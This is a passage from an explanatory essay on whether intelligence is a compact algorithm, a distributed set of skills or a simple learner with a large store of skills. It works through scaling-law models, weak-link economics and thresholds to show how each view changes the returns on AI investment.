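Human brains are also less tied to their original surroundings than the octopus example implies. People learn to fly helicopters and, as Byrnes points out, to steer unfamiliar robots within hours. They can do this partly because engineers design the controls for human hands, which supports Chollet's view that ability belongs to the whole system. But the same person can still learn to operate many very different machines.

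### Drexler's services

Chollet located most human ability outside the individual brain. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the abilities of AI could be similarly spread out. He argued that advanced AI could be a large and growing collection of services, each performing a limited task, rather than a single agent with its own goals. One service might translate documents, another design computer chips, and a third check the designs for faults.

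Such a collection could become general because some of the services would develop new ones. Suppose a hospital needs help scheduling its operating rooms. One system gathers past schedules, another selects a suitable type of model, and others train and test the model, which becomes the hospital's new scheduling service. The collection can handle medicine, logistics and machine learning even though no single system in it can handle all three.

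Drexler thought that many discussions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even if she knows little, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do, even if she is now slow to learn anything new. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by its competence at every intellectual activity. Drexler replied that an AI system can be extremely competent without continuing to learn, and that the system that learns need not be the one that performs the tasks.

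His model of intelligence is distributed, but it does not predict slow progress. The services that develop other services would also improve the tools of AI research. If one of them finds a better training method, developers can use it for translation, chip design and hospital scheduling, even though those products have separate skills. A forecaster therefore cannot infer low returns just because the finished systems are specialised.

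Since 2019, developers have put far more abilities into single models, such as GPT-3, than we would expect from the simplest version of this view. A language model can count as one very broad service in Drexler's account, but the broader the services become, the less we can learn from the account about whether abilities are separate.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun and another leading AI researcher argued in public over whether general intelligence exists, The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that the term is a name for human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which he said humans play badly because they cannot hold enough possible lines of play in memory or search through them quickly enough.

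Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing *general* intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns to solve. But he said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models come close to being such systems. He was also more impressed by human chess than LeCun was, because brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

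Hassabis's argument from theory does not help much with the question of returns, which depends on how much time and data it takes to learn a new skill. An ordinary laptop can also compute almost anything given enough time and memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason.

LeCun's chess example shows that humans have limits that chess programs do not share, but it does not rule out a general ability to learn. A person who plays chess poorly by a computer's standards can still have learned chess, law and carpentry with the same brain. Hassabis's point about the 747 is better evidence of this ability than his point about computation, because evolution did not prepare people specifically to design aircraft.

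### Adapting instead of being general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague extend LeCun's position. They reply to Hassabis that even if brains can compute anything in principle, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

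They propose a different goal for AI research, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this kind of intelligence could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns something new rather than by a long list of test scores, because there is no end to the skills that someone could test.

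The main practical argument from proponents of many separate skills is that specialized systems outperform general ones. DeepMind built and trained AlphaFold only to predict protein structure, and it greatly improved those predictions. Training one network on several tasks can help if the tasks share a common structure, but it can also cause negative transfer, in which learning one task makes the network worse at another. Given limited resources, proponents expect an AI that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry to do worse at each than a specialist would.

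Proponents of the many-skills view also cite language models that send each query to a selected part of the network, as a sign that even general systems work best when their parts specialise. This is weaker evidence than AlphaFold, because a single training process produces all the parts and the rule for choosing between them, so developers do not have to discover or pay for each specialism separately.

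Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a subject. They do not claim that specialist systems need much built-in expert knowledge. They expect engineers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system as computing power grows, but they think the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

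That makes their position less distributed than the title suggests. They want separate specialists and doubt that any single architecture will be best for everything, but they also recommend learning broad knowledge from unlabelled data and then adapting it quickly to each task. Improving that first stage could benefit all the specialists. How many resources each specialist would still need after that is an empirical question, and the paper gives no figures.

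### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet and LeCun draw on the same mathematical result, as does Hassabis in his concession. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two methods of searching for a good solution perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, provided that neither method tests the same option twice. Salamon and colleagues discuss similar results for methods of learning from data.

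Suppose an oil company can drill at three sites in a line, and each site either has oil or is dry. That gives eight possible maps. If the company strikes oil at the first site, four maps remain. The second site has oil in two of them, and so does the third. If all the maps are equally likely, drilling near a successful well does no better on average than drilling far from it.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that an AI good at everything is impossible. That is correct if "everything" means every problem anyone could define, with equal weight on each. Legg's theorem led to a similar conclusion through a different argument.

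But oil companies drill near their successful wells, because oil collects in fields that extend underground. Neighbouring sites tend to be alike, so the maps are not equally likely, and "drill nearby" is the better rule. The theorem's average includes an enormous number of maps where this rule would fail. With 100 sites instead of three, recording whether each site has oil takes 100 binary digits, and fewer than one map in a thousand can be described in under 90. Nearly all possible maps are therefore close to random, and no method could learn much from them. Real oil fields are not random, so a company can ignore almost all of the maps that make the two rules equal on average.

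The compact model requires only a method that suits the problems people actually face, and those problems have a lot in common. For example, causes come before effects, and objects usually stay where people leave them.

The theorem does not favour a collection of specialists either. It applies to every method, including one that identifies the type of problem and then calls on the right specialist. Averaged over all possible problems, such a collection does no better than a single simple algorithm. Both need assumptions that suit the world, and the theorem does not show whether a few broad assumptions are enough or whether chemistry and law each need thousands of their own.

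Goldfeder and colleagues add a more practical version of the argument. A system has finite energy, so if it divides that energy among infinitely many tasks, each task receives almost none. This assumes that every task needs its own share. If learning to read a graph helps with medicine, economics and engineering, the energy used to learn it benefits all three.

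## The case for a simple learner with a large store of skills

A student may learn to read graphs and to swim with the same brain and much the same learning process, but learning to swim will not help her read graphs. In the simple-learner model, this is the usual case. Its supporters agree with Byrnes that one fairly simple algorithm can learn almost anything, and with Hanson that most ability lies in a mass of specific content. They disagree with Byrnes about how much it takes to acquire that content. He expects an AI with the right algorithm to master a new subject in about a day, while they think even a very good learner needs substantial data, computing power or experience for each subject.

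### The bitter lesson

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson, that general methods with enough computing power tend to beat built-in human knowledge. The AI researcher Richard Sutton drew this lesson from 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical methods that relied on less human knowledge and more computation, and the statistical methods won. Sutton gives similar examples from chess, Go and computer vision. Researchers who build in their own knowledge usually get a better system at first, but then their progress levels off, while cheaper computing power keeps improving the general methods.

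Sutton also drew a second lesson, which points away from the compact model that his first seems to support. He called the contents of minds “tremendously, irredeemably complex” and told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetry. He said they should build in only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself. He expected a simple learner to acquire endlessly complicated knowledge.

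Sutton's examples come from fields with plenty of training data. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and speech recognisers learned from huge collections of recordings. A program that diagnoses a disease with forty known patients has far less to learn from. The winning methods also had some knowledge of their subject built in. Sutton says that modern vision systems still use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image. Engineers included it because a cat looks much the same in the left corner of a photograph as in the right.

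### Cannell's universal learner

Jacob Cannell, an AI engineer, applied the same division to people in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He thinks people inherit the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learn nearly everything else. He put the learned share of an adult mind at 99.999%, but did not show how he arrived at the figure. He was arguing against a view from evolutionary psychology that the mind is a collection of programs that evolved for particular jobs, such as recognising faces or avoiding predators. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a division similar to Cannell's in Byrnes's work, between a part of the brain that learns and a mostly hardwired part that sets its goals and rewards.

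According to Cannell, the same learner becomes a visual system if it trains on images and a speech recogniser if it trains on speech. This led him to agree with Hanson that a superintelligence's abilities will probably come mainly from content and computing power, even though his learner looks a lot like Byrnes's core.

Cannell returned to the subject in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). Yudkowsky had used AlphaZero as an example of how far software can outdo people. Cannell replied that AlphaZero surpassed human players only after practising on far more games than any expert plays in a lifetime. He added that an AI that designs a better learning algorithm for itself must then run a new training cycle to benefit from it.

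Byrnes could answer that human players are evidence for his view. If people can become experts after a few thousand games, the number of games AlphaZero needs is a weakness of its algorithm, and a better algorithm would need fewer. That is a fair reply, although a person who takes up Go can already count, plan and read a book about the game.

A reader of Cannell's 2015 essay objected that the learner isn't simple, because deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) covered many designs, and engineers had to adjust their settings for each task. Single models such as GPT-3 have since succeeded at many tasks, which has weakened this objection, but developers still do a lot of adjusting.

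### Intelligence as a useful shorthand

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that it makes sense to call one mind more intelligent than another even if a mind's skills are mostly separate. He compares "intelligence" with "strength". The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, which means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and many other things. People can say this without believing in a single essence of strength. The word is useful because these abilities usually go together. It stops being useful when they don't, as when people ask whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger.

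Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. Larger neural networks with better designs and more training data tend to do better at a wide range of tasks, so it is reasonable to call them "more intelligent". He adds that the idea of an intelligence explosion requires nothing more mysterious than this. If steroids are locked in a box that only a strong person can open, that person can use them to become stronger still. He says the example shows only that the idea makes sense, not that an explosion will happen.

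His comparison also shows why the shorthand is a poor guide to investment. Testosterone strengthens both arms and legs, while arm curls strengthen only the arms. Someone who knows that strong arms usually go with strong legs still can't predict whether a new training programme will strengthen both. In the simple-learner model, a better learning rule is like testosterone, and more chemistry data is like arm curls.

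### The quantization model

Sutton, Cannell and Alexander do not say how much each extra skill takes to learn or how much it adds. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a way to calculate both. They wanted to explain scaling laws, the smooth curves along which AI models improve as developers add parameters, data or computing power. Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to their networks. But particular abilities often seem to appear suddenly, and it is not obvious how sudden gains could produce a smooth curve.

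The quantization model makes three assumptions:

- Prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which Michaud and colleagues call quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't.
- Some skills are more useful than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which predictions require the skills follow a power law, so they fall steadily down the list but never reach zero.

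For a language model, the loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some loss is unavoidable, since nobody can always guess the next word. The rest comes from missing skills. Suppose the *k*-th skill on the list comes up in this share of predictions:

p<sub>k</sub> = k<sup>−(1+α)</sup> / Z

Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1, and α determines how quickly the frequencies fall. This α applies to skills, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' exponent applied to computing power. If α is 0.5, the fourth skill comes up an eighth as often as the first, and the hundredth a thousandth as often.

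Suppose also that each prediction depends on one skill, and that lacking the skill always adds the same amount to the loss. A model that has learned the first n skills then loses out only on the others, so its avoidable loss is proportional to the sum of p<sub>k</sub> over every k greater than n. For a long list, an integral gives nearly the same answer as the sum:

∫<sub>n</sub><sup>∞</sup> k<sup>−(1+α)</sup> dk = n<sup>−α</sup> / α

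The avoidable loss therefore falls roughly as n<sup>−α</sup>. To halve it, a model needs 2<sup>1/α</sup> times as many skills. That is 4 times as many if α is 0.5, but 1,024 times as many if α is 0.1. When α is small, the frequencies fall slowly and rare skills account for most of the loss:

| Skills learned | Avoidable loss left, α = 0.5 | Avoidable loss left, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 91% |
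| 10 | 24% | 75% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 47% |

The same figures explain the smooth curve. With α at 0.5, a model that has learned 100 skills gains the next one all at once, but this removes only about 0.04% of the avoidable loss it started with. A researcher who tests that skill alone sees failure and then sudden success, while the total loss falls in hundreds of steps too small to tell from a smooth line.

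Rare skills also need more data. Suppose a skill takes 100 examples to learn. If it comes up once in a million documents, developers need about 100 million documents. Under this rule, halving the avoidable loss takes 8 times as much data when α is 0.5 and 2,048 times as much when α is 0.1. Extra passes through the same documents may not help much. In the version of the model that *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses, repeating a text adds no new rare skills, because the text contains no examples of them.

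### From toy problems to language models

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on an artificial problem with 500 separate tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, a small network received a string of 0s and 1s and had to determine whether the number of 1s in three task-specific positions was odd or even. The network typically made no progress on a task for a while and then learned it quickly, and it learned the tasks roughly from most to least frequent. The total loss fell smoothly, much as the theory predicts.

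This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the same structure, since the researchers designed the tasks to be separate. They therefore examined Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. Across the six smallest models, the loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.083. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, halving the avoidable loss would take a model about 4,200 times as large.

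To look for the skills themselves, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped together those that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. Many groups made sense, such as one containing cases where the model continued a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08, and the researchers measured about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

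They found this encouraging, but the measurement is compatible with very different returns. If the exponent were −1.24, α would be 0.24, and halving the loss would take about 18 times as many skills instead of 4,200 times as many.

Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. On most tokens, the Pythia models' predictions improved at several model sizes instead of at one. Predicting those tokens may take several skills, or much of the learning may be gradual.

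*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far for sudden steps. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The loss on a token typically stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. For the same token, the drop came at about the same point in separate runs. Many of the drops came early in training and progressively fewer came later, in a pattern close to a power law. From this pattern and the shape of a typical drop, the researchers could reconstruct how fast the total loss fell.

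They also used the result to reduce the loss 11% faster during training, by favouring text whose tokens the model was about to learn.

However, predicting a single token can require more than one skill. To finish the line "2534 + 7261 =", a model has to recognise that the text is a sum and also be able to add. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that a sudden gain on a task could come from one reusable computation or from several partial ones learned at the same time. Wang and colleagues also fitted a single main drop to each token, so their method would tend to miss a series of smaller drops.

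A smooth power law in the total loss does not prove that skills follow one. According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the experiments in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) produced power-law improvement from data with no explicit power law, such as random walks across a network of points. Several theories can explain the shape of the overall curve, so the token-by-token results are stronger evidence.

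### Do the skills depend on one another?

The quantization model treats skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues suspected that this was too simple, and later work has given them good reason.

Even unrelated skills can affect each other, because they compete for the same training. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu, Michaud and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two separate odd-or-even tasks, one of which came up ten times as often as the other. The quantization model suggests that the rarer task should take ten times as long to learn. It took about twice as long, and the network made rapid progress on it only after learning the common one.

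If networks learned all skills in sequence, like falling dominoes, developers could halve the loss with 4 times as many training steps when α is 0.5, instead of the 8 times that the quantization model predicts. When α is 0.1, they would need 1,024 times as many instead of 2,048. In tests with 500 tasks, the best-performing networks generally fell between the two predictions. Rare skills may therefore take less training than the quantization model implies, but still a lot.

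Skills can also build on one another. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this by tracking when models from four families learned 91 small tasks during training. Some tasks combined others. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines forming the "-ing" word with writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one of the parts, and in 3 cases before both.

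The models also learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. The agreement was much weaker when each model was measured against its own best score instead of a fixed level of accuracy. The order was similar even for two models trained on very different text, one with a lot of computer code and the other with mostly ordinary language. If frequency alone set the order, we might expect those two to differ more, although both kinds of text probably contain plenty of practice at tasks this simple.

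These results favour a store of skills with many connections over a list of independent skills, and some theorists have started to include the connections in their models. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), for instance, models learn basic skills before advanced ones, and can combine two skills only after acquiring what both depend on.

### What a better learner would be worth

The simple-learner model predicts that a better learning rule will help in every field, but that each field will still need its own data, computing power or experience. Suppose an AI works in fifty fields, each with its own list of skills and an α of 0.5, and a new learning rule halves the number of examples it needs for each skill. The avoidable loss falls by about 21% in each field. If the developers instead keep the old rule and double their chemistry data, the loss falls by the same 21%, but only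 in chemistry. With an α of 0.1, the reduction is about 6% in both cases.

The new rule is clearly a better investment, but it can't replace data indefinitely. Suppose the AI initially needs 100 examples of each skill. To halve the avoidable loss without more data, the developers would have to cut this to about 12 if α is 0.5. If α is 0.1, they would have to cut it to a twentieth of one example, so the AI would have to work out most new skills without seeing any examples of them.

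Byrnes expects that. People invented rockets without any examples of rockets, and an AI with the core he describes could likewise derive new skills from what it already knew. The quantization model can't represent this, because it requires a fixed number of examples for every skill. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice, an effect their formulas leave out. Cannell's description also partly supports Byrnes, because Cannell's universal learner improves how it learns as well as what it knows. If a better way of learning is one of the skills in the store, acquiring it could make all the later ones easier to learn.

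Skills also vary in breadth. A network can memorise each sum separately, or it can learn to add, which is a single skill that covers them all. Michaud and colleagues count both a stored fact and a whole algorithm as one quantum. If a few very broad skills, such as checking one's own reasoning, account for most of a system's ability, the store of skills could be large and the compact model could still predict returns almost correctly.

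Supporters of the distributed model can object that the loss is the wrong thing to measure. The formula ranks skills by how often they come up in text, but a rare skill, such as designing a new vaccine, may be worth more than thousands of common ones. Developers can move such a skill up the list by training on data about it, as DeepMind did with protein structures, but somebody has to produce the data first. Experimental biologists had spent decades working out the structures DeepMind used. Having to work on each field separately is close to what Hanson expects, except that people supply examples instead of inventing a module.

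The formula also adds up the skills as if each mattered separately, so a model that lacks a skill does worse only on the predictions that require it. In real projects, lacking one skill often makes the others less useful. If an AI can do everything needed to run a pharmacy except notice dangerous drug combinations, its other skills are not worth much to the owner.

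## How each model changes the return on one investment

The effect of transfer on returns is easier to see when skills simply add up, so the following illustration assumes they do. The pharmacy's problem comes later.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory wants an AI to do 100 equally valuable tasks and has 100 units to invest, such as months of research. The AI's ability at a task is the square root of the investment that reaches that task, so doubling the ability takes four times the investment.

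In the purest compact model, every unit reaches every task, so each task receives all 100 units. The AI's ability at each task is then 10, and its total ability is 1,000. In the purest distributed model, each unit reaches only one task. The laboratory gives every task one unit, so the AI's ability at each is 1 and its total ability is 100.

If 10% of each unit carries over to every other task, each task receives its own unit plus a tenth of each of the other 99, or 10.9 units in all. The square root of 10.9 is about 3.3, so the total is about 330. Most of a unit's benefit now goes to tasks other than the one the laboratory spent it on, because a tenth of the unit reaches each of the 99 others.

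If the laboratory spreads N units evenly and a share t of each carries over to every other task, then:

total ability = 10 × √(1 + 99t) × √N

The marginal returns below assume that the laboratory spreads the extra unit in the same way as the rest:

| Share carried over | Units reaching each task | Total ability | Marginal return | Total after doubling the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 141 |
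| 10% | 10.9 | 330 | 1.65 | 467 |
| All | 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,414 |

The simple-learner model doesn't fit in a single row of this table, because a better learning rule belongs near the bottom and more chemistry data belongs near the top.

### Height and shape

Doubling the investment raises the total by 41% in every row, because t changes only the coefficient of √N. More transfer raises the total at every level of investment, but each further unit still adds less than the one before. A forecaster who believes in a compact algorithm therefore has reason to expect large returns, but not yet to expect that they will stop diminishing.

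Higher returns can still lead a laboratory to invest more. Suppose it keeps investing until another unit would add less than 0.5 to its AI's total ability. Without transfer, it stops at 100 units, and the AI's total ability is 100. With full transfer, it continues to 10,000 units, and the total is 10,000. Yudkowsky makes the related point that a $1 million innovation that improves every process by 1% is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company, because the larger company has more to improve.

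The exponent also affects how much transfer raises total ability. If ability rose with the tenth root of investment instead of the square root, full transfer would multiply the total by about 1.6 instead of 10, but the laboratory without transfer would still need 100 times the investment to catch up. The gap between the models could therefore look small when measured in ability and enormous when measured in money.

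To get a curve with a different shape, a forecaster has to assume something besides transfer.

### Learning the most valuable skills first

Separate skills do not by themselves make returns fall. Suppose each skill takes one unit of investment to learn, and the AI either has it or lacks it. If all the skills are equally valuable, the hundredth adds as much as the first, so total value rises in a straight line with investment.

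Returns fall if some skills are worth more than others and the laboratory starts with the most valuable. Suppose the second skill is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The first 10 skills are then worth 2.9 times as much as the first alone, the first 100 5.2 times, and the first 1,000 7.5 times. Each tenfold increase in investment adds about the same amount, so the curve is logarithmic. If the values fell at a different rate, the result could be a power law, like the one in the quantization model.

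This assumes the laboratory knows which skills are most valuable. If it added skills in random order, returns would be uneven but would not trend downward until it ran out of skills.

A compact algorithm can face the same falling returns. Yudkowsky describes a scenario called the "intelligence fizzle", which he does not believe. Engineers build an AI as able as John von Neumann, but it does much less interesting work than he did because scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Millions of copies achieve only logarithmically more than one. Since returns can fall because easy problems run out, even when the AI has no shortage of skills, falling returns are weak evidence about how minds work.

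### When one skill limits the rest

Complementarity means that the value of one skill depends on the level of others. Yudkowsky illustrates it with meals that each require a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of effort. The first hot dog also takes one unit, the second takes two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals take 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns, or 54 altogether.

Then someone invents a machine that makes buns for free. The cook saves 9 units, but the tenth hot dog costs 10, so the same 54 units still produce only nine meals. Yudkowsky meant this as an analogy for brains. If evolution makes one part much more efficient, the animal may not think any better, because its thinking may be limited by another part that takes a lot of resources to enlarge.

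The same problem arises when AI speeds up only part of a job. Suppose a drug company takes 100 days to test an idea, with 90 spent analysing data and 10 waiting for cells to grow. If AI makes the analysis ten times as fast, it takes 9 days. The whole test then takes 19 days, so it is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the analysis took no time, the company would still wait 10 days for the cells, so faster analysis can't make the whole test more than ten times as fast.

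Once the analysis takes 9 days, the company also has a new reason to invest in growing cells faster. Doubling the AI's speed would cut the whole job to 14.5 days, while halving the time the cells take to grow would cut it to 14. Growing cells originally took up only a tenth of the work.

A limit can be softer than this. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, treats an AI's intelligence as the product of its software and its hardware. Each has diminishing returns while the other stays fixed. One version of his model is:

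output = S<sup>α</sup> × H<sup>β</sup>

S is the quality of the software and H is the amount of hardware. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling the software alone raises output by 41%, but doubling both doubles output. A laboratory's output therefore grows with an exponent of 0.5 if it can improve only its software, and linearly if it can increase both in the same proportion. Output has no ceiling, unlike with the cells, but a scarce input changes the exponent, which transfer alone did not.

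Transfer matters more when skills are complementary. In the distributed version of the 100-task example, if the laboratory spent another 100 units on a single task, the AI's ability at that task would rise from 1 to about 10, and its total ability would rise by 9%. But if the finished product were only as good as its weakest skill, this spending would not improve the product. With full transfer, it would, because every unit also strengthens the weakest skill.

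### Weak links in the economy

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to the whole American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They assume that production requires every task in a fixed set. They call these tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit how much the rest can produce.

How much the scarcer tasks hold back total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, total output depends entirely on the scarcest task. At 1 or above, unlimited productivity in a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

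They then imagine that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all the others stays the same. Total output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

Here s is the share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) that those tasks account for at the start, and σ is the elasticity. They apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, and to cognitive work, which they take to be a third:

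| Elasticity | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise GDP by just under a fifth. In this formula, the gain depends heavily on the last few tasks. If 100 tasks have equal shares of GDP and the elasticity is 0.3, making half of them infinitely productive multiplies output by about 1.3, and making 99 of them infinitely productive multiplies it by about 7. If all 100 are infinitely productive, output has no limit.

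These gains look small because of the assumption that other output stays the same. If machines did all the cognitive work, many office workers would look for jobs in nursing, construction or other work that still needed people, and output there would rise.

Jones and Tonetti offer some evidence that the elasticity is low. Studies of how easily machines replace workers across the economy mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these values as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because the studies also capture businesses switching tasks from people to machines. They also note that the share of business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since the late 1990s, despite a huge increase in computing power. We would expect this if computing has become plentiful and other things have become scarce. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes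 that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

Their history of automation also suggests that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do a few of them. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, at least 87% of the productivity growth in American business since then would not have happened. However, they used ChatGPT to count the automated tasks, and their results depend heavily on its answers. In their main estimate, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. That minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation has spread half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply.

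They use this history to simulate two futures. If AI continues the general pattern of automation since 1950, economic growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite in the model before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even the fast version takes decades, because growth explodes only after machines take over the last weak links. These figures are preliminary, and by May 2026, a month after the draft, Jones was presenting a fast version in which growth reached 13% by 2040.

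### How general an improvement has to be

Weak links limit the gains from narrow improvements much more than the gains from general ones. In Jones and Tonetti's model, doubling the output of every task doubles total output, whatever the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If a compact algorithm could improve every task at once, no task would be left as a weak link.

This is close to the main objection in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The post attributes most of the disagreement with Jones to different beliefs about how general-purpose AI will be. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, based on a forecast that robots will match a typical human worker at general labour around 2030. On this view, people would then no longer be the weak links, so the elasticity would hardly matter. Other limits, such as energy, would remain.

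The blog's argument is sound if such robots arrive on time, but it offers little evidence that they will. It relies partly on tests of cognitive work, including measurements by the organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete, and claims that the same pattern extends to physical tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may do for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building, which an AI could not do without a machine that can reach behind the wall, however much it knew about wiring.

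A compact algorithm could remove the bottlenecks between mental skills but leave those that depend on equipment, energy or waiting for an experiment to finish. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks different views of these limits explain much of why AI researchers expect far more growth than economists do.

### Thresholds

Returns can also jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a view in which general intelligence is like a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. Before then, even good work on the other gears adds little power.

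In the 100-task example, suppose one missing insight prevents any transfer between tasks. When the laboratory finds it, transfer rises from zero to 10%, and total ability jumps from 100 to 330 with no added investment. After that, further investment again brings diminishing returns, though on a higher curve. To gain another 230 points, the laboratory has to invest 188 more units, almost twice its total investment up to then. A graph of its progress would show a jump followed by a near plateau.

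Yudkowsky discusses a possible jump of this kind in human history. People may have achieved so much more than chimpanzees mainly because they could pass on what they learned. If so, going from passing on none of it to passing on 1% might have been worth more than going from 1% to 99%, and AI could not repeat the gain. He replies that the printing press seems to have brought greater returns than speech or writing did, which is surprising if people had already received most of the benefit. He accepts that humans have crossed some thresholds but is extremely sceptical that we have already crossed all the big ones.

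A jump can also happen without a missing insight. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about one project in 38,000. At 99% it completes 37% of them, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. The AI may have improved gradually at every step, but a customer who pays only for finished projects would see it go from useless to reliable. Complementarity can therefore turn smooth progress in skills into sudden progress in results. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly warns that a quantity can rise smoothly and still have dramatic effects once it passes a critical point.

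These thresholds are possible but not necessarily likely. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, 2018) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. If a test score normally rises by 2 points a year and one invention adds 20 points, the jump is worth ten years. Such large jumps are extremely rare in other technologies. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that they were more likely with artificial general intelligence (AGI), but called this an open question.

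Returns could grow gradually or jump under either the compact or the distributed model. Researchers could improve one compact algorithm in many small steps, each useful as soon as they found it. Byrnes expects a jump because he also believes that AI systems lack the core of the algorithm. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, returns can still jump when researchers add the last skill that a valuable project needs.

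### What the models predict

Each model still makes some patterns more likely than others:

| Model | Level of returns | Smoothness | Likely bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | High, because one advance helps with nearly every task | Smooth if partial versions of the algorithm work, with a jump if they don't | Mostly outside the mind, such as equipment, energy and slow experiments |
| Distributed | Low, because each advance helps with few tasks | Many small gains, falling if the best skills come first, with jumps when a project gets its last missing skill | The weakest skill a project needs |
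| Simple-learner | High for a better learning rule, low for data about one field | Smooth on average, but often sudden for a single skill | Fields where data or experience is scarce |

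## What happens when gains are reinvested in AI research

The laboratory with 100 tasks received its investment from outside. Once its AI can do research, the laboratory can use each gain to produce the next. Returns may still diminish, but progress can speed up if the AI supplies extra research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

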